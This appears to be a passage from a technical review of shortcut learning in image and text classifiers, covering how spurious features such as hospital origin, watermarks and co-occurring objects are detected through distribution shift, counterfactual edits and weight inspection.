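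Pathology laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models, large networks that other developers adapt to particular tasks. All ten strongly represented the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models mistook one type of cancer for another, the paper traced the errors to images of the other type from the same centre. A developer who knows each image's centre could therefore find this shortcut in the errors. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models in which correcting for stains and other differences between centres didn't eliminate drops in performance.

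*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can encode information about the centre without relying on it. Measuring reliance takes an experiment like that of Zech and colleagues. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) sets one up for pathology by training models on data in which class and centre are increasingly correlated.

### Whether accuracy on the two distributions rises together

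Shifted test data matters less for choosing a model if the model with the best held-out accuracy is usually the best on other distributions too. Miller and colleagues (2021) reported that this is nearly always the case. Across many models, they found an almost linear relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) dispute that the pattern is general.

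Both patterns can arise with the digits. Suppose a model follows colour on a share a of the images where shape and colour disagree. Its accuracy is 0.75 + 0.10a on the training distribution and 0.75 + (q − 0.75)a on test data where colour matches the label with probability q. If q is 80%, both accuracies rise with a. If q is 10%, each percentage point that a model gains on the training distribution by following colour lowers its test accuracy by 6.5 points. But if models differ mainly in how well they recognise shapes, their two accuracies will rise together even when q is 10%. The pattern therefore depends on the size of the shift and on which models researchers compare.

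Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared the wrong selection of models. They started with ten networks that differed only in their random seed, using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. They retrained each network's last layer 100 times, with ten seeds and ten training lengths. In nearly all cases, the versions of one network that did better on held-out data did worse on the shifted data. The trade-off became more obvious when they added classifiers trained with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. Among those classifiers, accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on shifted data rose together at first, but beyond a certain point further gains on held-out data came with losses on shifted data.

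The pattern disappeared when the researchers kept only models trained for ten passes through the data and plotted all ten networks together. These models had similar held-out accuracy but widely varying accuracy on shifted data, which resembled a result from an earlier large study. The researchers found inverse patterns between held-out and shifted accuracy on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of research abstracts whose test data came from a different period.

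Hu and colleagues also found that the rankings matched under their mildest shift but barely matched under the extreme ones. When they changed only the association between hair colour and gender, the network with the lowest held-out accuracy had the second-highest accuracy on the shifted portraits.

In a more recent inverse case, from outside image classification, Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem, based on a sample of the values that the algorithms try to minimise. Both algorithms use only the order of these values, so stretching the scale unevenly while preserving the order does not change their behaviour. A model that used the values had an R² (the share of variation in the outcome that its predictions explain) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems but only 0.23 on stretched ones. A model that used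 only the ranks scored 0.66 on both. Anyone who chose the model with the higher score on ordinary problems would have picked the worse one for stretched problems.

Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide for choosing between models when the distribution shift is mild or the models rely on spurious features to a similar degree, but a poor one when only one of them uses a shortcut.

### How different the environments have to be

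Data from a second hospital won't expose a shortcut that works equally well there. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* formalizes this for a simplified model with Gaussian features, in which the label Y is a linear function of the intended features plus noise. In environment e, the spurious features equal μₑ·Y plus noise, so μₑ sets the strength and direction of their association with the label. If μₑ is the same in every environment, the intended features can't be identified even from unlimited data.

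If it differs, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²),

where d is the total number of features, k the number of intended ones, m the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the spurious associations vary between environments. Multiplying by m gives the total number of examples, which is then proportional to k(d − k)/γ². For a given γ, spreading the same examples over more environments doesn't help in this formula, whereas doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. A few environments that differ a lot can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

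The digits illustrate the effect of γ. If colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 100 images from each. If the rates are 84% and 86%, that takes about 2,500 images from each.

A few environments may not be enough, however, because the formula assumes that they vary the association in every spurious direction. For d − k independent directions, this requires at least d − k + 1 environments. For example, if two hospitals use different scanners but position patients the same way, comparing them would expose only the scanner shortcut. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

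The paper's experiments agree with the theory, but its results on real images are hard to interpret. In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features that a method found from 20% to 100%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with IRM rose from 74% to 86% in the "high diversity" version of the dataset. However, that version also had a much weaker overall association between bird and background, and ordinary training improved from 68% to 84%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from the weaker association rather than from comparing environments.

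Tanaka and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison of more data with more varied data. For pairs of algorithms that use the order of values at least in part, the models that used values had an R² of at most 0.28 on stretched test problems. Adding stretched copies of the training problems raised it to at least 0.53, while doubling the training set with new, unstretched problems left it at 0.27 or below.

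Sufficiently diverse data doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm will find the intended features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* constructs cases in which an exhaustive search could find these features from a moderate number of examples but no efficient algorithm could, assuming a related search problem is as hard as researchers believe. These are worst cases, and the paper identifies several conditions under which efficient methods work.

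### Other explanations for a drop, or for no drop

A shortcut is only one possible reason for accuracy to fall at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues list differences in which patients a dataset includes, how severe their disease is and how people assigned the labels. In their own data, a scan from Mount Sinai counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Such differences can also raise accuracy, for example if a doctor hand-picked only clear cases for the new dataset.

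Researchers can test some of these alternatives. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from publications and websites, and X-rays of other patients, taken from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on scans from a hospital system in Spain. The published X-rays may have shown the disease more clearly than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. So the researchers counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained with simpler models. These results make a shortcut the most likely explanation, though they don't exclude every other cause.

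Tanaka and colleagues could interpret their drop more directly, because stretching the values left the correct answer unchanged for the algorithms that use only their order. For algorithms that use the values themselves, stretching also changed the correct answer, so a drop could just mean that the model failed to adjust to that change.

The absence of a drop is also weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, because a shortcut can work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray at the new hospitals as well as the old ones, and that patients' positions in the image differed in similar ways in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained at the new hospitals could therefore have come from shortcuts. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected genuine signs of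 the disease, whereas the estimate from an external test alone would have been half.

Training a model to ignore everything that differs between hospitals can also discard useful information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the scanner or hospital may be associated with how severe a patient's disease is or why a doctor referred them. Removing such information may eliminate a shortcut, a legitimate signal or both.

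If the association holds where people use the model, the shortcut does not reduce accuracy there, but users may want more than accuracy. Zech and colleagues describe a network that assigns a higher probability of pneumonia to scans from portable machines. It might be accurate at many hospitals, since doctors order portable scans for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knows that the patient is very ill.

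## What does changing one feature at a time reveal?

Recolouring a handwritten digit doesn't change which digit it is, so a developer can recolour every image and compare a model's predictions before and after without labels. A model that uses only shape gives the same predictions. The best model that uses both shape and colour changes its decision on every image, and its probability for label 1 moves by 0.598 each time, for example from 0.944 to 0.346. The developer can see this reliance on colour without finding a counterexample in the held-out data.

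Edits can also distinguish a shape-only model from a colour-only one when shape and colour always match in the held-out data, which no statistic on that data can do. Recolouring one digit makes the two models give different answers, because it pairs a shape and a colour that never occur together in the training distribution.

Halving the change of 0.598 and squaring the result gives 0.0895, the squared error that reliance on colour added when colour matched the label on half of the images. The developer can edit shape, the intended feature, in the same way. Swapping the shapes and keeping the colours moves the model's probabilities by only 0.29 and changes none of its decisions, so those decisions don't depend on the digit's shape.

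Editing a feature measures how much a model relies on it, but not whether that reliance is a fault. On MCOLOR, colour is the genuine feature, so recolouring an image changes the correct answer, and a good model should change its prediction. A developer who claims that an edit doesn't change the correct answer is using knowledge of the task that the examples and labels don't provide.

### An edit that provably keeps the answer

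Tanaka and colleagues studied the task of predicting which of two optimisation algorithms does better on a function. Nobody has to judge whether the answer has changed in this task, because the algorithms use only the order of the function's values. They take the same steps if the values 1, 2 and 10 become 1, 5 and 6. But many of the model's input features are statistics of the values themselves, such as how well a quadratic curve fits them, and these do change.

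Their Rubber Ruler Test uses this difference. After training a model on ordinary functions, the researchers rescale the values of each test function to run from 0 to 1 and pass them through a random function ψ:

ψ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(s(u)) du / ∫₀¹ exp(s(u)) du,

where s is a smooth curve through randomly drawn heights. The exponential is always positive, so ψ always rises and the order of the values survives. The researchers then rerun both algorithms, recompute the features and measure the model's R² again.

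The test set had 240 problems, ten versions of each of 24 functions. On every problem, the chance that one algorithm beats the other was the same before and after stretching. Of the 59 features, 36 depend only on the order of the values or on where the sampled points lie, so stretching did not change them. It changed the other 23, so any change in the model's predictions must come from those.

| Features the model received | R², original problems | R², stretched problems |
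|---|---|---|
| All 59, computed from values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| All 59, computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Both sets together | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Only the 36 that stretching leaves alone | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Adding the 23 changeable features to the other 36 raised R² from 0.45 to 0.85 on the original problems but lowered it from 0.45 to 0.23 on the stretched ones, where the model could have done better by using only the 36. Adding the rank-based features hardly helped, because the model kept using the values. R² for random forests and boosted trees also dropped, from 0.83 to 0.17.

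Only part of the gain from 0.45 to 0.85 came from a shortcut. The rank-based features reach 0.66 without any information about the values' size, so the 23 features must also carry useful information about order that the 36 lack. The remaining 0.19 is only a rough estimate of the shortcut's contribution, because doubling the training data raised the rank-based score to 0.74.

The rank-based features scored lowest of the three full sets on the ordinary test but highest, by a wide margin, on the stretched problems. There is strong evidence that the value-based model relies on irrelevant information. With four more random draws of the stretching functions, its R² was between −0.04 and 0.13, worse than the 0.23 in the table. It is less certain that the value-based model performs worse than the 36-feature model. When Tanaka and colleagues also resampled the 24 functions, the 95% interval for that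 difference ran from −0.10 to 0.62, so the order might reverse on other functions.

### Firemen next to a peafowl

No such proof exists for photographs, so someone has to decide which changes leave the correct answer the same. Păduraru and colleagues tested a classifier they had trained on ImageNet, on top of CLIP. Their method BEE, which proposes cues from a classifier's weights, had linked firemen to the class "fire truck". They used an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts. They did the same for two other cues.

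| Animal in the picture | What the longer prompt added | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with the addition | Named as an absent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% fire truck |
| Mexican hairless dog | a man in a chair reading a newspaper, the dog in his lap | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% crossword |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% American lobster |

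The classifier never chose the absent class when the animal was alone. ImageNet's validation set is unlikely to include a peafowl with firemen, so a developer reading its errors would have had no reason to suspect this cue.

Ten other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse with the additions. All ten recognised every peafowl when it appeared alone. With firemen in the picture, accuracy fell to 4.6% for the old, simple AlexNet, 30.1% for ResNet-50 and 81.5% for the more recent Swin-B. For the Bernese mountain dog, ResNet-50 dropped from 73.9% to 54.5% and Swin-B from 95.2% to 72.6%. These networks don't build on CLIP, so Păduraru and colleagues suspect that the associations come from ImageNet. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the other networks also mistook the peafowl for fire trucks.

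The generated images' artificial style isn't a problem in itself, because the classifier recognised nearly all the generated peafowl and Bernese mountain dogs when they were alone. But the generator might draw a worse peafowl when the prompt also asks for firemen. The researchers therefore made 40 pictures with ChatGPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter. The classifier got all 20 pictures without a firefighter right and half of the others, and every mistake was "fire truck". The researchers report the same pattern for news photographs, without giving a number. The effect therefore isn't limited to one generator, but its size differs between the two. Even with only 20 firefighter pictures, the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 27% to 73%, far above the first generator's 5.3%.

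The other possible explanation is that any second object would distract the classifier, for example because a peafowl that shares the picture with people takes up less of it. This explanation is unconvincing for the peafowl, because distraction should spread the errors over many classes, and almost 99% of them were "fire truck". It is harder to dismiss for the dogs, because only about 42% of the errors on the Bernese mountain dog and 37% of those on the Mexican hairless were the class associated with the cue. Their prompts also changed more than the cue. One added pasta, and ImageNet has a class for carbonara. The other put the dog in a man's lap, and the classifier recognised this breed less than half the time even without the change. A more direct control would add something irrelevant, such as gardeners next to the peafowl, and check that accuracy stays near 100%.

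These tests also compare two separate sets of pictures, not the same picture before and after an edit. Changing one thing is easier in text. Păduraru and colleagues trained a second classifier to pick out chest examination notes that report no abnormal finding, and BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to that class. Adding the phrase to every note doesn't change the diagnosis, but it lowered the share of abnormal notes that the classifier caught by 2.2 percentage points. This effect is much smaller than the one found with the firemen, but there is less doubt about its cause.

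### A watermark on every image

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" class have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that none of the carton images in the validation set have one. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images overall. Error analysis would therefore flag cartons as a weak class, but it couldn't trace the weakness to the watermark, because neither the misclassified cartons nor the correctly classified ones have it.

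The researchers overlaid a transparent watermark on every validation image. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tested, and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50. Reliance on the watermark can't explain the whole drop. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of the new errors were probably predictions of other classes. A mark across the middle of an image can also cause errors by hiding part of the object.

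Better evidence comes from adding the watermark to images of cartons. It hid part of each carton, which should have made the carton harder to recognise, yet ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, to 88%. Every model in the comparison improved on cartons, by 8 to 52 points, including versions of CLIP with no ImageNet training. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton images in LAION, a web collection used to train some of those versions. The test watermark spelled the Chinese word for "shortcut" rather than a factory's name, so the models seem to respond more to the presence of a watermark than to its wording.

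### Rewriting sentences

Language researchers made such edits by hand before they had good text generators. One well-known form is the contrast set (Gardner et al., 2020), in which experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that alter the correct label, and check whether the model's answer changes too. This is like editing the digit's shape instead of its colour. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the other kind of edit, which removes a suspected spurious feature and keeps the label.

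The researchers started with the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. GPT-4o read training pairs without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One pattern checks for a negation word in the second sentence. After discarding duplicates, faulty code and patterns that weren't reliably associated with a label, they kept ten.

They then tested whether two models used the patterns. GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern and preserve the relation between the sentences. The pattern's own code checked that it was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the label. For each accepted rewrite, the researchers calculated

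Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair),

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. A pattern counted as confirmed if the average Δp was below −3 percentage points and statistically significant.

They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. Reducing the word overlap between the two sentences lowered BERT's probability that the second follows from the first by as much as 15 points, and removing negation words lowered its probability of a contradiction by about 8 points. A training method that used the confirmed patterns raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set in which word overlap is misleading.

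Of the ten patterns, the one that failed for both models had the strongest association with its label. It looks for "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. A strong association doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a pattern, as Ravuru and Srivastava conclude, but this pattern doesn't demonstrate that. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words did. But the researchers had only 27 usable pairs for it, compared with 421 for negation. By their own estimate, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

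On film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the patterns it could test, zero of five in one dataset and zero of eight in another. These patterns were words such as "terrible" and "superb", and removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average. The rewritten review had to express the same opinion, presumably in other words, so the test shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words, not that it ignores words of this kind. A classifier of opinions should behave this way. The result comes from a single training run, but it is a useful check that the procedure doesn't confirm every pattern with a strong association.

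To save work, Ravuru and Srivastava screen each pattern before making any edits. Unlike the edits, this screen needs counterexamples, meaning training examples that have the pattern but not its associated label, such as pairs with a negation word and no contradiction. They drop the pattern unless the model predicts the associated label more often on these counterexamples than on examples without the pattern. If a pattern always occurred with its label, there would be no counterexamples to test, and the method would miss the kind of shortcut that edits are best at finding. All ten patterns passed the screen for both models, so it excluded nothing here, and a developer who suspects a perfect association could skip it.

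### Did the edit change anything else?

Changing one feature fairly measures how much a model relies on it only if the correct label stays the same, nothing else relevant changes, and the edited input resembles one the model could receive in use.

The label is the easiest to check, because a person can read the edited examples. A reviewer checked 100 of the rewrites that Ravuru and Srivastava had accepted. The pattern was gone in 98, and the label was still correct in 94. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 sentence pairs. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a model that classified every pair correctly would lower its probability of contradiction by up to ten points on average. The measured effects for BERT were between about 7 and 15 points.

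Two facts reduce this worry. The five failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", and on a more lenient reading the reviewer accepted all 50. The researchers also used the same rewrites for both models. For three patterns, BERT's predictions changed and RoBERTa's changed by less than three points. If those rewrites had often altered the correct label, RoBERTa should have reacted too. This comparison can't rule out altered labels for the six patterns to which both models reacted.

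Even when the label is sound, a feature that changes the prediction may not be spurious. In online comments, removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 43 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. The method lists both patterns as spurious. Most people would agree about the religious terms, but an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic.

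Unwanted changes are harder to detect in images. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) removes and adds pacemakers, chest drains and other possible shortcuts with a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. The method adds some noise to a real scan and then removes it in steps. At each step, a classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards including or omitting one, while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. Halfway through, the method also begins confining changes to the small regions that have changed most.

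They tested the method on networks whose reliance on the device they could control by varying the share of patients with the disease who had the device in the training scans. They measured each network's AUC on held-out scans with the same association and on a balanced set. The last column gives the average absolute change in predicted probability after the edit.

| Disease and device | Diseased patients with the device | AUC, same association | AUC, balanced | Change after edit |
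|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The change after the edit grew with the strength of the association, as expected if the change measures reliance. The same was true for rulers in photographs of skin lesions and for smiles as a cue to age in portraits. The networks that relied most on the device had the highest held-out AUC on data with the same association.

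But the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. The edit moved predictions by 0.12 even for the network trained on balanced pacemaker data, where pacemakers didn't help predict the label. That is nearly as much as the 0.13 for chest drains in the most biased network. Small side effects of the edit probably cause some of the movement, and they may differ between devices. A developer who measured 0.13 on a single network and had nothing to compare it to couldn't tell whether the network relied on the device.

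The sign of the change shows whether an edit raised or lowered the prediction. For the most biased pacemaker network, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability of disease by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced network, both averages were within 0.02 of zero because increases and decreases cancelled out. In the most biased chest drain network, adding a drain raised the probability by 0.22 on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. Perhaps the edits didn't remove the drains completely, or the network also used something else that scans with drains had in common.

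The generator can also learn the same association as the classifier. If nearly all scans with a pacemaker show an enlarged heart, a generator trained on them may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker, and the prediction will probably change. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier that guides the edits only on patients with the disease. They concede that some edits still change more than the intended feature.

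A network may react to a blurred patch or a badly pasted object just because it has never seen one, in which case the edit measures the network's response to unfamiliar images rather than its reliance on the edited feature. Some unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because an edit is most useful when it creates a combination that the training data lack. Researchers can estimate how much the network reacts to editing itself by adding an equally unusual but irrelevant object, or by editing a part of the image with no suspected cue.

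### Someone has to suspect the feature

Each of these tests started from a suspicion. Stretching a function's values made sense only to someone who knew that the algorithms ignore everything except the order of those values, and overlaying a watermark on ImageNet images made sense only to someone who had noticed the cartons. If an edit doesn't change the predictions, it shows only that the model doesn't rely on that one feature for the examples the developer edited.

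A model may still use a feature even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" whenever a picture contains water or a boat. Removing the boat from a picture of a lake doesn't change the prediction, although the model uses boats. Ravuru and Srivastava dealt with this by removing several patterns at once when an example had more than one. They acknowledge that this credits each pattern with the combined effect, which can overstate its influence. In the online comments, all ten patterns passed for BERT when removed together with others, but only nine passed when removed alone.

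Repairs are also harder to verify when a model uses several shortcuts. Li and colleagues made composite pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, that usually match the car. Many training methods that made models rely less on one of these two cues made them rely more on the other. A developer who fixes one shortcut therefore has to repeat the edits for every other cue on the list.

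Researchers have also started to automate the search for features that a model might wrongly rely on. One way is to have a language model propose patterns, but each pattern has to fit into a line of code, which rules out features such as topic or writing style. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, edit images first and name the changed features afterwards. They use an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a single visible property such as skin colour or lighting. Their method, Detect, finds the settings that most affect the classifier's output, changes them one at a time and keeps those that shift the classifier's score by more than a threshold. A vision-language model then describes what changed in the picture and labels the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects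 glasses, the method found pictures in which changing the eyebrows or the sunlight altered the prediction.

This removes the need to list features in advance, but something must still decide which ones are relevant. Chen and colleagues leave that judgement to the vision-language model, and define a feature as irrelevant if changing it never alters the correct label. Their generator's settings also don't fully isolate single properties, so changing the glasses may also change the shading around the eyes. The generator scores 0.75 on a measure of this isolation, compared with 0.54 for an earlier choice of settings. It also learns from the same distribution as the classifier, so if two features always occur together in its training images, it may have no setting that changes one without the other.

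## Can inspecting the model replace new data?

A shortcut that doesn't show up in the errors may still be visible in the model. The best linear model of the coloured digits gives label 1 a probability of 0.056 + 0.291·shape + 0.598·colour. The coefficients show that colour counts for about twice as much as shape, without a counterexample or an edited image. Even when shape and colour always match, coefficients distinguish a shape-only model from a colour-only one, which no held-out statistic can do.

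A deep network has millions of weights, none of them labelled "colour", so developers have to work out what the weights respond to. Three kinds of evidence might help: associations in the dataset, attributions (scores for how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction), and the network's weights or internal representations.

### Associated, decodable or used

Associations in the dataset are the easiest to calculate, but they describe the data, not the model. In MultiNLI, the word "never" raises the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction by a factor of 2.86, according to Ravuru and Srivastava. This number is the same for BERT and RoBERTa because they learned from the same pairs, yet RoBERTa ignored some of the patterns that BERT used. A search for associations can also miss a cue that the model learned. Păduraru and colleagues point out that averaging over a large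 dataset can hide rare concepts, and Yang and colleagues found that a network can learn a pattern from one to three images.

Finding a feature inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it either. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained networks on CelebA's hair-colour task, then fitted a simple classifier to predict gender from the last layer's activations. The classifier's AUC was 0.982 for a network whose training images followed the association between hair and gender 99.5% of the time, and 0.972 for a network trained on nearly balanced data. The second network did far better in its worst group, so although both networks encoded gender, they didn't rely on it to the same degree.

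### BEE compares weights with words

Păduraru and colleagues' method, BEE, is based on inspecting the weights directly. It requires a pretrained model with a shared space for images and text, such as CLIP.

1. Build a linear classifier on top of CLIP, with one weight vector per class. Each vector starts as the embedding of the class name, for example "waterbird".
2. Train the classifier on the labelled images and leave CLIP unchanged. The weights for "waterbird" drift from the name towards whatever else helps to predict the label.
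3. Caption the training images, extract keywords from the captions, and remove everything related to the classes. A language model and WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, do the removing. "Bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat".
4. Rank the remaining concepts for each class. With w_k for the learned weights of class k and c for the embedding of a concept, the score is w_k·c minus the smallest value of w_j·c over all classes j.
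5. Sort the scores, smooth them with a moving average, and draw a straight line from the first to the last. Keep the concepts above the point where the curve falls furthest below the line.

The subtraction in the ranking step removes concepts that are similar to every class. If "lake" had a similarity of 0.3 to the waterbird weights and 0.1 to the landbird weights, it would score 0.2 for waterbirds and zero for landbirds. On Waterbirds, 294 concepts remained after filtering, and the final list for waterbirds included "water", "lake", "boat" and "lifeguard". On ImageNet, where the researchers filtered with WordNet alone, 368,170 remained.

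None of these steps uses the classifier's mistakes, so BEE can name a cue even when the data contain no counterexamples. This is an advantage over error-based methods, but it requires that the captions mention the cue and the embedding preserve it. Captioning models leave out many details. Păduraru and colleagues concede that the embedding may also lose low-level pixel features, so BEE could miss a scanner's noise pattern or a faint blur.

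The classifier must also use the cue in a roughly linear way, because the method compares one weight vector with one concept at a time. A cue that matters only in combination with another could get a low score. To support this assumption, Păduraru and colleagues cite evidence that spurious and intended features tend to be linearly separable in a network's last layer. They also cite work with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a network's activations.

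A high score doesn't prove that training taught the classifier the association. The score uses only the final weights, and "firemen" was probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's embedding space from the start. The concept may also share part of its embedding with an intended feature, which would make the two hard to tell apart by similarity. The peafowl pictures showed that firemen do affect predictions, but Păduraru and colleagues ran that kind of test on only three ImageNet cues, so we don't know how many of the others do.

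The filter supplies the knowledge of the task, but it is imprecise. Given the phrase "yellow and black bird standing", Llama 3.1 kept "standing", while GPT-3.5 kept "yellow and black standing". A bird classifier should use plumage, so GPT-3.5's version would list an intended feature as a suspected shortcut. For offensive comments, BEE's list includes "troll" and "hate", which a moderator might reasonably count as signs of offence.

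### A search through all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, left this judgement to people. They searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. The network's score for a class is a sum of 2,048 terms, each an activation in the second-to-last layer times its weight for that class, plus a constant. Across the training images of one class, many of these terms rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds those joint patterns, and the score for class k becomes

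f_k(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + α₂₀₄₈(x) + constant,

where each α is the contribution of one pattern. For hummingbirds, one pattern responded to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the class's training images.

For each of the 128 patterns with the most variance, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to make that pattern's contribution as large as possible. They kept the ten patterns whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently. They needed the robust network because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise at this step.

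A machine learning researcher then looked at the generated image for each pattern, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps of where the contributions came from. The researcher marked a pattern as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the class object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and found 337 spurious patterns. A second person checked them and kept 322, about 3% of the 10,000 patterns shown, in 233 classes.

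The number depends heavily on the criteria. An earlier search by Singla and Feizi used looser criteria and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, but it missed the hummingbird feeder. That search examined single neurons, and the most important neurons for a class often responded to similar images.

To test whether a feature alone could trigger the class, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They sorted nine million images by how much the feature contributed. For hummingbirds, the top images mostly showed red flowers, so they had to search Flickr for feeders. Several ordinary ImageNet networks also classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, even when a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting on the feeder. The researchers note that test performance can't reveal this kind of mistake because ImageNet's test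 images always show an object from one of its classes.

They collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and measured how well a network's class probability separated them from real test images of the class. An AUC of 1 would mean that no photograph of the feature alone scored higher than a real image of the class. The robust ResNet-50 reached 0.63, and ConvNeXt-L, a larger network trained only on ImageNet, reached 0.80. These figures probably overstate the problem for photographs in general. The researchers kept a picture only if at least two of four networks, including the robust ResNet-50, had misclassified it, so the AUC doesn't measure how often a network would mistake an arbitrary picture of a feeder for a hummingbird.

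Repairing the network gives more direct evidence that it used the spurious patterns. When the researchers removed the patterns' positive contributions from the robust network's scores, its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76 and its test accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost accuracy came from classes such as "puck", where the object is often outside the cropped test image and the network had been relying on the surroundings. As expected, the shortcut had been raising held-out accuracy.

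### Explanations when nobody knows the shortcut

Heatmaps like these are a common way to check a model for shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same signal to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if it switched more than 85% of those images to the class trained with the signal. A normal model had to switch fewer than 10%, for every signal and class.

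The table gives their results for dog breeds and the tag. Each number is the structural similarity of two heatmaps. The researchers consider values above 0.75 high and those from 0.2 to 0.4 weak. The first two columns compare a model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. The last column compares the two models' heatmaps for images without a tag.

| Heatmap method | Spurious model, match with tag | Normal model, match with tag | Both models, untagged images |
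|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag almost as much for the model that ignored it as for the model that relied on it. With plain gradients, they highlighted it slightly more for the model that ignored it. The gap between the two models was wider on the hand X-rays, at 0.09 to 0.21, but a bright tag on a heatmap would still be weak evidence of a shortcut. For the blurred background, no method reliably showed that a model relied on it.

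Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of untagged images wouldn't alert a developer. The last column supports this only weakly, because similarities around 0.4 mean that the two models' heatmaps did differ. A better argument is that a developer usually has a single model, with no clean version to compare it to, and nothing in an untagged image points to a tag.

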